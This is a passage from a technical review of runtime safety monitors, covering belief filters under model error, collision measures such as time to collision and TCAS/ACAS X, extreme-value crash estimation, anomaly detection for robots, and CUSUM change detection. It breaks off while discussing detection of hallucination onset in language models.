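The entropy is 1 when failure and safety are equally likely, and 0 when the outcome is certain. Training minimises the average entropy plus a penalty for using sensors. A reading that pins down the robot's position has little value under this measure if every position it might be in is equally safe.

Udupa and Fu simulated a robot that carries a chemical between two laboratories across a map of 45 locations, where two moving obstacles may collide with it. Ten sensors each cover one to four locations and miss what is there 15% of the time. At each step, the monitor can read at most one sensor. They scored the monitor's forecasts by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. An "oracle" with constant access to the true state provided the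 best achievable score.

| Steps ahead | Random sensor choice | Trained sensor choice | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.058 |
| 15 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 |

The trained monitor closed 69% to 75% of the gap between random choice and the oracle, at lower sensor cost. The oracle's score became much worse as the horizon grew, because more chance events could still occur. At 15 steps, these events accounted for most of the trained monitor's remaining error.

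However, random choice is an easy baseline to beat. Udupa and Fu did not test a monitor that only tries to estimate the current positions of the robot and the obstacles as accurately as possible. Their results therefore show that choosing sensors well helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from choosing them with future safety in mind.

### What a wrong model does to the estimate

All of these methods can give a precise but wrong answer if the model is wrong. Suppose the safe machine in the first example actually rattles in 30% of steps, but the engineers assumed 10%. After three rattles the correct belief is 0.23, but the monitor reports 0.85, and more rattles would raise its estimate further.

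Errors in the dynamics often do less damage, because new observations keep correcting the belief. If the true chance of entering the hazardous state is 0.01 per step, half of what the engineers assumed, the correct belief after three rattles is 0.73, not far from the 0.85 their model gives. In *Hidden Markov Model for the detection of a degraded operating mode* (2012), a filter for a simulated optical device gave nearly the same estimates when it used a failure rate ten times too low or twice too high. *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016) gives an upper bound on how much the beliefs of two filters can differ when one has the right transition probabilities and the other has the wrong ones. The bound is reassuring when the probabilities are nearly right, but it is of little use for rare situations, for which engineers may have hardly any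 data.

Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, examined this problem by learning hidden Markov models from simulated runs. In a test with two robots, a model with a single estimate for each probability underestimated the risk of almost half of the records. Most of these errors were small, but in a system designed to include very rare situations, such models sometimes rated highly dangerous records as low risk.

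To address this, they learn a range for each probability. The ranges start wide and shrink as data accumulate, and the monitor reports the highest risk given by any model within them. It handles the unknown probabilities much as Junges and colleagues handle open choices, and uses the same model-checking method. If the true model lies within the ranges, the reported risk is never lower than the risk an ideal monitor would report using the true model.

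This protection leads to extra alarms. Suppose the engineers know only that the machine enters the hazardous state with a probability between 0.01 and 0.04 per step. After two rattles, the belief lies between 0.30 and 0.64, and a cautious monitor reports 0.64. With a threshold of 0.6, it raises the alarm after two rattles, one step earlier than the original monitor. But a machine that stays safe is ten times as likely to begin with two rattles in a row as with three, so false alarms also become more common.

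Skurka and colleagues found that in the smaller tests, the cautious monitor's false-alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's, while it missed fewer hazards. It also did much better than the neural monitor of Cairoli and colleagues, though they point out that the neural monitor was designed for systems whose dynamics involve no chance. In one test, the cautious monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate, about eleven times as long as the version with single estimates.

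Ranges protect against wrong numbers in a model, but not against states or variables that the model leaves out. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the variables from a model of the game snakes and ladders, even the cautious monitor underestimated the risk on a significant number of records. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that their monitor never overstates safety on average, provided that the model errs on the side of danger and the beliefs are well calibrated, meaning that a state given a probability of 30% is the true state 30% of the time. They can make their model of the tanks' dynamics cautious, but they estimate the sensor errors from ordinary simulations and cannot prove that those estimates are cautious.

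Conditions may also change after engineers have fitted the model. *Robust Filtering and Propagation of Uncertainty in Hidden Markov Models* (2020) warns that filtering alone is not enough when the model's parameters vary over time in unknown ways. The risk of rare hazards is hard to estimate even in a fixed simulation. On a landing problem with 10,760 states, all the methods Skurka and colleagues tried gave estimates far from the ideal monitor's. They think this may be partly because so few simulated runs ended in a collision.

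## How is collision risk judged from distance, speed and near misses?

Collision warnings often use a much simpler model than the detailed one needed by the filters in the last section. They assume that both vehicles will keep moving as they are. A radar or camera measures the distance between the vehicles and how quickly it is shrinking, and the monitor calculates when they would collide. It cannot measure what the drivers or pilots will do in the meantime. Traffic engineers call proxies like this predicted time to collision *surrogate safety measures*, because they stand in for crashes, which are too rare at most places to study directly.

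### Time to collision

The best-known measure is *time to collision*, which dates from the early 1970s. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, give the standard definition for one vehicle following another:

time to collision = gap ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed).

A car that is 30 metres behind another and 10 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 3 seconds. If the car behind is no faster than the car ahead, the time to collision is infinite.

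This assumes that both speeds stay the same. If the leader is braking, so that the closing speed rises by 4 metres per second every second, the follower closes 10t + 2t² metres in t seconds. That distance reaches 30 metres after about 2.1 seconds. *Modified time to collision* includes acceleration in this way, but assumes that the acceleration stays constant.

An alarm set to sound at a time to collision of 3 seconds therefore doesn't guarantee 3 seconds of lead time. The following driver gets 3 seconds if both speeds stay constant, but 2.1 seconds if the leader is braking as above. If the following driver brakes in time, there is no collision from which to measure lead time.

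Time to collision can also miss the danger of following too closely. Suppose two cars are driving 10 metres apart at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Their speeds are equal, so the time to collision is infinite, the same as for two cars a kilometre apart. Now the leader brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the follower reacts after one second and brakes just as hard. By then the gap has shrunk to 7 metres and the follower is 6 metres per second faster, so the time to collision is 1.2 seconds. Both cars are now slowing at the same rate, so the difference in speed remains and they collide 1.2 seconds later. The time to collision was infinite until the leader braked, and by the time it was short, the follower could no longer avoid the crash.

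*Time headway*, the gap divided by the follower's speed, does reflect this danger. Here the headway is a third of a second. If both cars brake equally hard, the follower needs a headway at least as long as the driver's reaction time, so a driver who takes one second to react should have stayed at least 30 metres back. But headway alone does not show whether the follower is keeping its distance or closing fast.

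Other measures are based on what the driver would have to do to avoid a collision. In the first example, a follower 30 metres behind and 10 metres per second faster must brake at 1.7 metres per second squared or more to avoid hitting a leader that holds its speed. That is gentle braking on a dry road, but it may be impossible on ice. *PRISMA* (de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues, 2023) points out that the required braking indicates little about risk until it is compared with the braking the car can achieve. The *crash potential index* makes this comparison by estimating the probability that the required braking exceeds what is available.

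### Crossing paths and sideswipes

When two vehicles cross paths at a junction, *post-encroachment time* is the time between one leaving the area where their paths cross and the other entering it. If a car clears the area and a cyclist enters it 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Because it records what happened, it requires no assumption about future speeds, but it cannot warn anyone involved. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of 56 sources, found that no single measure is valid everywhere, and that post-encroachment time suits crossings and encounters with pedestrians but is available only after the event.

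The ordinary time to collision also misses sideswipes, in which two vehicles scrape along each other's sides. A two-dimensional version calculates one time for closing the lengthwise gap and another for closing the sideways gap. Each time is valid only if the vehicles would also overlap in the other direction at that moment, and the result is the shorter valid time. Suppose a truck is 1.5 metres to the side of a car and drifting towards it at half a metre per second. Their sides would meet in 3 seconds, but that time does not count if the car will have pulled clear of the truck by then.

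This calculation works less well for a truck with a trailer, because the cab and the trailer can point in different directions during a lane change. Behera and colleagues therefore calculate the risk for each part separately. They simulated 30 cases in which such a truck cut in front of a car. Their measures identified 14 of the 15 sideswipes, while the existing two-dimensional formula identified 7. For rear-end collisions, their measures did about as well as existing ones. This was a small simulator test, but it shows how much a measure can miss when it simplifies the geometry.

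All these times still depend on an assumption about what the vehicles will do next. de Gelder and colleagues replace that assumption with recorded traffic. If x is the present situation, y is one way it might develop and C is a crash, the risk is

P(C | x) = ∫ P(C | x, y) p(y | x) dy.

De Gelder and colleagues estimate from recordings how likely each possible future is, simulate whether it ends in a crash, and average over the futures. Thousands of simulations would take too long on the road, so they run them beforehand and interpolate between the results. The output is a probability, which is easier to interpret than a number between zero and infinity. But it is hard to check, because nobody knows the true risk of a single traffic situation. They could only test whether their estimates rose and fell as expected.

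### How aircraft measure time instead of distance

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) carried by airliners works on the same principle. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates their distance, direction and altitude from the replies. It operates independently of air traffic control, as a last resort if controllers fail to keep aircraft apart. In its 2011 booklet on TCAS, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces the system's development to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon. Some prototypes from the 1960s and 1970s worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that the designs would raise too many unnecessary alarms in busy airspace.

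The central quantity in TCAS is *tau*, the distance between two aircraft divided by their closing speed, which approximates the time to their closest approach. Two airliners meeting head-on at a combined 900 knots are 12 nautical miles apart when tau is 48 seconds. If one is overtaking the other at a closing speed of 60 knots, they are only 0.8 nautical miles apart at the same tau. An alert threshold in seconds gives both pairs about the same time to act, while a threshold in miles would alert the first pair too late or the second needlessly early.

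At slow closing speeds, however, tau is misleading, as it is for the tailgating car. With a threshold of 35 seconds, the overtaking aircraft could come within 0.6 nautical miles before tau triggered an alarm. At lower closing speeds it could come even closer, and a small turn would then bring the two together much sooner than tau indicated.

The designers therefore modified tau. At long range and high closing speed, the modified version is almost the same as the original. As the closing speed falls, the distance at which the alarm sounds levels off at a fixed minimum instead of shrinking towards zero. For cruising airliners, the more urgent alarm has a minimum of 1.1 nautical miles, so it would sound well before the overtaking aircraft came within 0.6 nautical miles.

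TCAS also applies a vertical test, since aircraft can safely pass over one another. It calculates the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude, or compares their altitude difference with a fixed threshold when their vertical closing speed is low. It raises an alarm only if both the horizontal and vertical tests indicate danger. A later version added a filter that blocks the more urgent alarm when the other aircraft will pass well to one side.

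### Two alarms and five seconds to respond

TCAS has two stages of alarm. The first, a *traffic advisory*, announces "Traffic, traffic" so that the pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. The second, a *resolution advisory*, is in effect a command to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. The seconds in the table are values of tau from a 2024 FAA circular.

| Own altitude (feet) | Advisory | Command | Minimum distance for the command (nautical miles) |
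|---|---|---|---|
| 500–1,000 above ground | 20 s | none | none |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 0.20 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 s | 20 s | 0.35 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 s | 25 s | 0.55 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 s | 30 s | 0.80 |
| Above 20,000 | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 |

The thresholds are tighter near the ground, where aircraft routinely fly closer together and longer warnings would cause more unnecessary alarms.

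Splitting the alarm into an advisory and a command allows early warnings without making crews change course every time. An advisory can have a loose threshold because it takes a moment of the crew's attention. A command needs stronger evidence because it takes the aircraft off its cleared altitude and may disturb other traffic. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* classes the advisory as an amber caution, which needs immediate awareness, and the command as a red warning, which needs an immediate response. In training slides from 2024, the FAA tells crews not to manoeuvre in response to an advisory. Some operators of AI agents review the agents' actions in similar stages.

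TCAS allows for the pilot's response time when it calculates a command. For the first command, it assumes the pilot will begin to manoeuvre within 5 seconds, accelerate vertically at 0.25 g and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If it later strengthens or reverses the command, it allows only 2.5 seconds for the response and assumes a harder manoeuvre.

Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 8,000 feet and another is coming straight at it at the same altitude. The command to climb sounds 25 seconds before they would meet. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, the usable lead time is 20 seconds, enough to climb about 460 feet. This exceeds TCAS's target of 350 feet of separation at this altitude. But a pilot who takes 10 seconds to respond climbs only about 335 feet, which is below the target. In the lowest band in which TCAS gives commands, a 5-second response leaves 10 seconds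 to climb about 210 feet, so there is much less room for delay.

If both aircraft have TCAS, their units exchange messages so that one commands a climb and the other a descent. This fails if a pilot manoeuvres against the command, as happened in a near miss over Japan in 2001 and a fatal collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The next version of TCAS was better at reversing its commands in such encounters. It also replaced the command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old command always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots had responded by going faster.

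According to safety studies that the FAA cites, TCAS reduces the number of near midair collisions by more than 90%, though it also causes a few that would not otherwise have happened. TCAS offers no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, and it cannot give a command if the other aircraft doesn't report its altitude.

### ACAS X and alarms calculated in advance

TCAS projects the other aircraft's path and applies fixed rules to the result, while its successor, ACAS X, works with probabilities. According to the FAA circular, the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, keeps a probability distribution over the other aircraft's position and velocity, much like the beliefs in the last section, and allows for uncertainty about what the other pilot will do. It then combines a lookup table that engineers calculated in advance with further calculations on board. It does not use tau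 or the fixed distances directly.

The table lists a very high penalty for a collision and a small one for disturbing the crew. An invented example shows how such penalties can produce an alarm. A second aircraft is descending towards the first one's altitude and will probably level off 1,000 feet above it. Waiting carries no penalty if the second aircraft levels off. If it keeps descending, the penalty is 600 units, which is less than for a collision because a later command might still prevent one. Issuing a command now carries a penalty of 10 units if the second aircraft levels off and 40 if it does not.

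| Chance that it keeps descending | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of a command |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| 2% | 12.0 | 10.6 |

It is better to wait at 1% and to give the command at 2%. The switch comes at about 1.8%, a threshold that follows from the costs, which somebody had to choose.

The FAA states that ACAS Xa reduces collision risk as well as TCAS does but gives fewer commands, because it filters out many encounters with a low estimated risk. TCAS uses fixed distances, so it tends to give unwanted alarms when aircraft land side by side on closely spaced runways, where they are near each other on purpose. An optional extension, ACAS Xo, lets the crew designate one aircraft that they can see within six nautical miles. The system then suppresses alarms about that aircraft while still monitoring all the others.

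Better estimates of collision risk do not help where a warning system is designed to withhold the alarm. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people, according to the US accident investigators' statement *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (NTSB, 2026). AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* adds that the airliner's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, worked as designed but gave no command because of its altitude limits. TCAS withholds all commands below about 1,000 feet above the ground, so the crew could get an advisory, the first stage of the alarm, but no instruction on what to do. The airline had also adopted the FAA's rule against manoeuvring on an advisory alone, according to slides from an NTSB board meeting (2026).

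ACAS Xa keeps the same limits at low altitude. ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, is still in development. In a simulation described in the NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), fitting the helicopter with ACAS Xr cut the risk of a near midair collision by more than half, without changing the airliner's limits.

### From near misses to a crash rate

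The measures described so far apply to single encounters. Road authorities also need to know which junctions are dangerous, but waiting for enough crashes to find out can take years, and people may die in the meantime. Near misses are far more common than crashes. The simplest way to estimate crash risk from them is to assume a fixed ratio, such as one crash for every thousand near misses, but the ratio may differ from place to place.

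*Extreme value theory* avoids this assumption. Hydrologists use it to estimate floods larger than any on record, and in 2006 Songchitruksa and Tarko applied it to crashes at junctions. Analysts divide their observations into blocks, such as 20-minute periods, and keep only the shortest time to collision in each. They make these times negative so that the most dangerous value is the largest. For example, −0.5 seconds is worse than −2, and 0 is a crash. They then fit a curve to these maxima and extend it to zero.

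The curve is the *generalised extreme value distribution*. The theory shows that the largest of many independent values tends to follow it, for a wide range of underlying distributions. The probability that a block's maximum is at most x is

G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}.

The location μ sets where the maxima are centred, the scale σ how widely they spread, and the shape ξ how quickly the extreme end of the curve tails off. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes G(x) = exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}. The probability of a crash in a block is 1 − G(0).

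Suppose μ is −2 and σ is 0.4, so that the closest encounter in a typical block is about 2 seconds from a collision. A collision, at zero, is then (0 + 2) ÷ 0.4 = 5 scale units above the location. If the shape is 0, the crash probability is 1 − exp(−e⁻⁵), or about 0.67% per block. If the shape is −0.1, the square bracket is 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and its tenth power is about 0.001, so the probability is about 0.1%. If the shape is −0.2, the bracket is zero and so is the crash probability.

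The zero arises because a negative shape gives the curve an upper limit, at μ + σ ÷ |ξ|. With a shape of −0.2, the limit is −2 + 2 = 0. A fitted shape of −0.25 would put it at −0.4, meaning that no two vehicles could ever come within 0.4 seconds of a collision. No road is that safe, so such a result reflects the choice of curve more than the traffic.

The three curves look much alike in the range where analysts have plenty of data:

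| Shape | Blocks with an encounter under 1.5 s | Blocks with an encounter under 1 s | Crashes expected in 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 8% | 67 |
| −0.1 | 23% | 5% | 10 |
| −0.2 | 21% | 3% | 0 |

With a hundred blocks, an analyst would expect 25, 23 or 21 encounters under 1.5 seconds, depending on the shape, and chance could easily produce differences of that size. Yet the choice of shape can change the estimate from 67 crashes to none.

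### A study of near misses in Waymo's data

*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (Anis, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to sensor recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. The recordings come in 20-second segments and track the surrounding vehicles ten times a second. The study covered six road sites, two each in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

Anis and colleagues calculated a two-dimensional time to collision for every pair of vehicles, assuming that each vehicle would hold its current acceleration and steering angle. They represented vehicles as circles and defined a collision as two circles touching. They treated each pair as one block and kept its shortest time if this was under 3 seconds. That left 422 extreme near misses, between 45 and 108 per site.

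They then fitted four versions of the extreme value model in each city. The simplest used one fixed curve for both sites. The most detailed let the curve differ between the sites and shift with the speeds and accelerations of the two vehicles. They compared the versions using the *deviance information criterion*, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with the model's complexity, so lower is better. The most detailed version had the best score in all three cities, with improvements of 6.43% to 10.56%. In San Francisco the score fell from 276.1 to 246.95. A difference of more than 10 points counts as strong evidence for the model with the lower score.

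This shows that speed and acceleration help to describe how near misses vary, but not that the crash probabilities are right, because the score measures only the fit to near misses. The published averages for the simplest models give some reason to doubt them. In San Francisco the location is −2.50, the scale 0.43 and the shape 0.30. With these values, the formula gives a crash probability of about 3.4% per pair, or five crashes among the 153 pairs at the two sites, which seems far too many for a few short recordings of city traffic. In Phoenix the near misses were closer, averaging 1.2 and 1.4 seconds at the two sites against 2.0 and 2.2 in San Francisco, but the fitted shape is −0.55 and the crash probability is only about 0.05%. Phoenix therefore appears to be about 70 times safer despite its closer near misses, almost entirely because of the difference in shape.

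The shape also depends on which other variables the model includes. When Anis and colleagues added speeds and accelerations for Phoenix, the shape changed from −0.55 to slightly above zero, so the curve no longer had an upper limit. The choice of blocks may contribute to the problem, because the theory applies to the largest of many independent values, while each block here contains at most 200 readings of the same two vehicles, taken a tenth of a second apart.

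The study describes its estimates as real-time, but they are best suited to showing a road authority that a site has become more dangerous. They are less suited to warning a driver, because the shortest time to collision between two vehicles is certain only once they have moved apart.

### Most near misses end safely

Three members of the Waymo team, Anis, Lord and Zhou, later contributed to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), which criticises this use of near misses. The paper argues that countless encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, that there is no agreement on which value signals danger until the time is very short, and that the link between near misses and crashes varies with the setting and the threshold. In the view of Li, Cao and colleagues, who wrote it, such measures can rank encounters by severity but cannot give the absolute risk. They add that extreme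 value theory does not solve this, because it relies on strong, hard-to-verify assumptions about the shape of the distribution's tail.

The first part of this objection has a good answer, which is that extreme value theory does not assume encounters below 1.5 seconds are likely to end in a crash. The method fits a curve to the safe encounters and uses their spread to estimate how often one would reach zero seconds, meaning a crash. If nearly all encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely, a well-fitted curve should give a low crash probability.

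*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of this kind, in which a hundred volunteers in a driving simulator overtook slower vehicles on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. They completed 1,287 passes, and nine further attempts ended in head-on collisions. For each completed pass, the time to collision was the distance to the oncoming vehicle at the end of the manoeuvre, divided by the sum of the two vehicles' speeds. It was below 1.5 seconds in 463 passes. Adding the nine crashes gives 472 close encounters, of which 1.9% ended in a collision (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 3.1%).

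The extreme value model used data from only the 463 safe passes, not the crashes. Its location parameter was −0.993 and its shape parameter was −0.236. The paper prints the scale parameter as 0.0383, which would make a crash impossible and is probably a misprint for 0.383. With 0.383, the formula gives a crash probability of 1.8%, close to the observed 1.9%. So 98% of the encounters below 1.5 seconds ended safely, as Li and colleagues would expect, and these safe encounters still contained enough information to estimate the crash rate.

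The second part of the objection is harder to answer, because one success does not show that the tail will have the right shape elsewhere. With only nine crashes, a prediction of 1% or 3% would also have fallen within the confidence interval. The test also had advantages over a study of real roads, since it involved one kind of manoeuvre under controlled conditions and the simulator recorded every crash. Drivers may also take risks in a simulator that they would avoid on the road.

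de Gelder and colleagues take a middle position. They note that extreme value estimates have successfully predicted how often crashes happen, but that assuming a fixed distribution is justified only with a lot of data. The estimates may also inherit whatever is wrong with the underlying measure. If the time to collision treats cars as circles or misses sideswipes, the curve describes the wrong near misses. And a curve fitted to past encounters takes no account of later changes in how people drive.

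Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) later addressed some of these faults in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*. They replaced the circles with rectangles of each vehicle's actual length and width, and added near misses with kerbs and central reservations. At 28 sites along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami, their risk estimates for encounters between vehicles had an AUROC of 0.89 on stretches of road and 0.82 at junctions, compared with 0.79 and 0.75 for encounters with kerbs and central reservations. However, they define risk as the probability that the time to collision falls below a critical threshold. A high AUROC therefore shows that the model is good at identifying encounters that will become very close, but not how many of those will end in a crash. Finding that out would require comparing the estimates with crash records from the same roads.

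## What can a monitor do without a model of the hazard or records of past failures?

Collision monitors rely on a simple assumption about how vehicles will move, and road authorities can learn from near misses. The operators of a new machine may not know how it could fail, and it may never have failed while anyone was recording. They usually do have a long record of the machine working normally. A monitor can use this record to detect when the machine behaves differently, but it then has to treat that difference as a proxy for danger.

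### Unusual readings and dangerous ones

Engineers build an *anomaly detector* by collecting records of normal operation, fitting a statistical description to them and scoring each new reading by how badly it fits. The simplest score is the distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. If a pump normally runs at 60 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, a reading of 64 °C scores 2 and one of 52 °C scores 4. Detectors with several sensors also use the relationships between readings, since a temperature that is normal under heavy load may be abnormal in an idle pump.

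Suppose the danger is a coolant leak, which raises the average temperature to 65 °C without changing the spread. By Bayes' rule, a reading x multiplies the odds of a leak by p₁(x) ÷ p₀(x), where p₁(x) is how common that reading is with a leak and p₀(x) is how common it is without one. A reading of 64 °C multiplies the odds by 6.5. A reading of 52 °C divides them by about 500,000, because leaking pumps run hot. Yet the anomaly detector gives the 52 °C reading twice the score of the 64 °C reading, because it uses only p₀. Its ranking would be right if p₁ were the same for every reading, so that a failing pump was equally likely to show any temperature.

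Doing without p₁ has an advantage, though. The same detector may catch a blocked outlet or a worn motor that nobody thought to model.

A hazard can also produce normal readings. For the first hour of a leak, a pump may stay at an ordinary 61 °C. If some pumps were already leaking when the engineers collected their data, the detector will treat leaks as normal. Normal readings may also change later, for instance when the pump moves to a hotter building.

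### A robot monitor trained only on successes

Anomaly detection suits robots that learn by imitation. A person demonstrates a task, and a neural network learns to turn camera images and joint positions into similar movements. The demonstrations all succeed, so the training data contain no failures. Failures also take many forms. When one robot tried to put a square nut on a peg, it sometimes failed to pick up the nut, dropped it on the way or left it tilted.

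Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built a monitor for such robots using only successful runs. Their most consistent score comes from a second network, which learns to transform observations from those runs into values that follow a standard bell curve centered on zero. The score is the squared distance of the network's output from zero, which tends to be larger for observations unlike those in the successful runs.

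The alarm threshold changes during the run because some stages of a task normally produce higher scores than others. Xu and colleagues set aside some successful runs and used part of them to calculate the average score at each moment. In the rest, they measured each run's largest deviation from that average. They set the threshold far enough above the average that 95% of these runs stayed below it throughout. This should limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs, provided new runs resemble the ones set aside.

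They compared several scores on four simulated tasks and on two tasks with real robot arms, which folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Their main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that do not. Guessing gives 50%. The best score in each test averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These figures somewhat overstate what an operator could expect, because an operator has to choose a score before knowing which one will do best. A monitor with a balanced accuracy of 76% that raised false alarms on 5% of successes would catch only 57% of failures.

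The alarms often came just as something visibly went wrong. The score jumped when the gripper lost the nut, when two arms dropped a hammer while passing it between them, and when an attempt to fold the towel failed. These alarms are detections if the onset is the slip itself, but early warnings if it is the end of the failed run, since an operator could still stop the robot before it did anything worse. Speed matters for stopping the robot in time. A rival method, which compares batches of 256 planned movements, took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 for the new score. The rival method usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have finished.

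Harmless novelty caused false alarms on the real robots. In one test, the towel started crumpled, with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. In another, the robot wiped up the spill with a green towel after training with white and grey ones. The robots still succeeded in 52% to 76% of these runs. But when Xu and colleagues used thresholds from familiar conditions, many of the scores flagged most runs, sometimes including nearly all the successful ones.

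Some of these alarms were reasonable. The successful runs were often slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but those runs have to be collected first. In simulation, where the change was a 10-centimetre camera shift partway through, the original thresholds still worked well. It therefore takes case-by-case testing to find out how much novelty a monitor can tolerate.

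### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

A monitor is better at detecting a small but lasting change when it adds up evidence across readings than when it scores each reading separately. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of noisy readings rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th reading. The change was invisible on a plot, but a method that added up the evidence detected it 60 readings after it began.

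That method is *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for quality control in factories. Factories already used Walter Shewhart's control charts from the 1920s, which raise an alarm when a single measurement falls outside fixed limits. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that these charts are simple but can be unacceptably slow to detect small changes, because they ignore all earlier measurements.

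CUSUM compares two distributions: f₀, which describes the readings before the change, and f₁, which describes them afterwards. Each reading x provides a piece of evidence called the *log-likelihood ratio*:

ℓ(x) = log[f₁(x) ÷ f₀(x)].

This is positive if the reading is more typical of the changed state and negative if it is more typical of the original one. CUSUM adds each new value to a running sum W, but resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

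W(n) = max{0, W(n − 1) + ℓ(x(n))}.

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Suppose the readings have a bell-shaped distribution and the change raises their average by one standard deviation. Then ℓ(x) = x − 0.5, where x is the number of standard deviations a reading is above the old average. In the invented example below, the average is higher from the fourth reading onwards and the threshold is 4.

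| Reading | Distance from old average | Evidence | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.5 (alarm) |

None of these readings would trigger a control chart with limits at three standard deviations, but together they are strong evidence of a change.

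The reset stops a long normal period from hiding a later change. Before the change, the evidence averages −0.5 per reading, so without the reset the sum would be around −500 after 1,000 normal readings. After the change, the sum would rise by an average of 0.5 per reading and would need about another 1,000 readings to get back to zero.

### How long CUSUM takes

If false alarms are rare, CUSUM's average delay after a change is approximately

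delay ≈ log(average number of readings between false alarms) ÷ D(f₁‖f₀).

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which here is the average of ℓ(x) after the change. It measures how much evidence each reading supplies. The numerator is roughly how much evidence the monitor needs before an alarm is safe enough.

For a rise of one standard deviation, D is 0.5. With one false alarm per 1,000 readings, the delay is log(1,000) ÷ 0.5, or about 14 readings. With one per 10,000, it is about 18. (The formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, and a more precise calculation gives about 10 and 15.) Making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than five readings to the delay. A control chart that tests each reading separately would take about 55 readings on average with one false alarm per 1,000 readings, and about 300 with one per 10,000.

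Small changes take much longer to detect because D grows with the square of the shift. For a rise of half a standard deviation, D is only 0.125, and the approximate delays grow to 55 and 74 readings. How long a delay lasts depends on how often readings arrive. A delay of 14 readings is two weeks if they come daily and a fraction of a second if they come 60 times a second.

No method has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM at the same false-alarm rate, which is the usual standard of comparison. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM's delay approaches the minimum as false alarms become rare, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly the minimum for any given false-alarm rate. Xie and colleagues note that a control chart is the best choice for someone who instead wants the highest chance of catching the change on the first reading after it occurs.

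These proofs also assume that the readings are independent and that the engineers know both distributions. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, point out that there are usually enough normal data to estimate f₀, but that f₁ describes an anomaly that perhaps nobody has seen. Engineers often set f₁ to the smallest change they want to detect, and the method can fail badly if they guess wrong. If they design for a rise of one standard deviation and the real rise is 0.4 standard deviations, the evidence averages 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 per reading. The sum then still tends to fall after the change, and CUSUM may take a very long time to detect it.

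One remedy is to run several CUSUMs side by side, each designed for a different change. Another is to estimate f₁ from the latest readings while the monitor runs. Wang and Xie write that such methods need more computation or memory, or take longer to detect a change.

### A quick alarm can still come too late

CUSUM minimises the delay in detecting a change, so it can warn of harm only if the change comes before the harm. Its lead time is the time from the change to the harm, minus the delay. If a leak begins 200 readings before the pump overheats and CUSUM takes 14 readings to detect it, the lead time is 186 readings. If the change and the harm happen together, the lead time is −14 readings, and even a perfect change detector can report the harm only after it has begun.

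Text from language models is a case of the second kind. A model that is supposed to rely on a document sometimes *hallucinates*, stating things the document does not support. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, treated the first hallucinated token as the change and counted the tokens between it and the alarm. The test data were 2,700 responses in which people had marked any hallucinated passages, and 943 of the responses contained at least one.

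Itkin's monitors used 33 measurements for each token, such as how probable the language model considered it. From these, Itkin estimated a divergence of 3.5 between normal and hallucinated text. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible average delay is then log(100) ÷ 3.5, or 1.3 tokens. Real monitors were far slower:

| Monitor | Average delay for onsets it caught | Share of onsets caught |
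|---|---|---|
| Linear score, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
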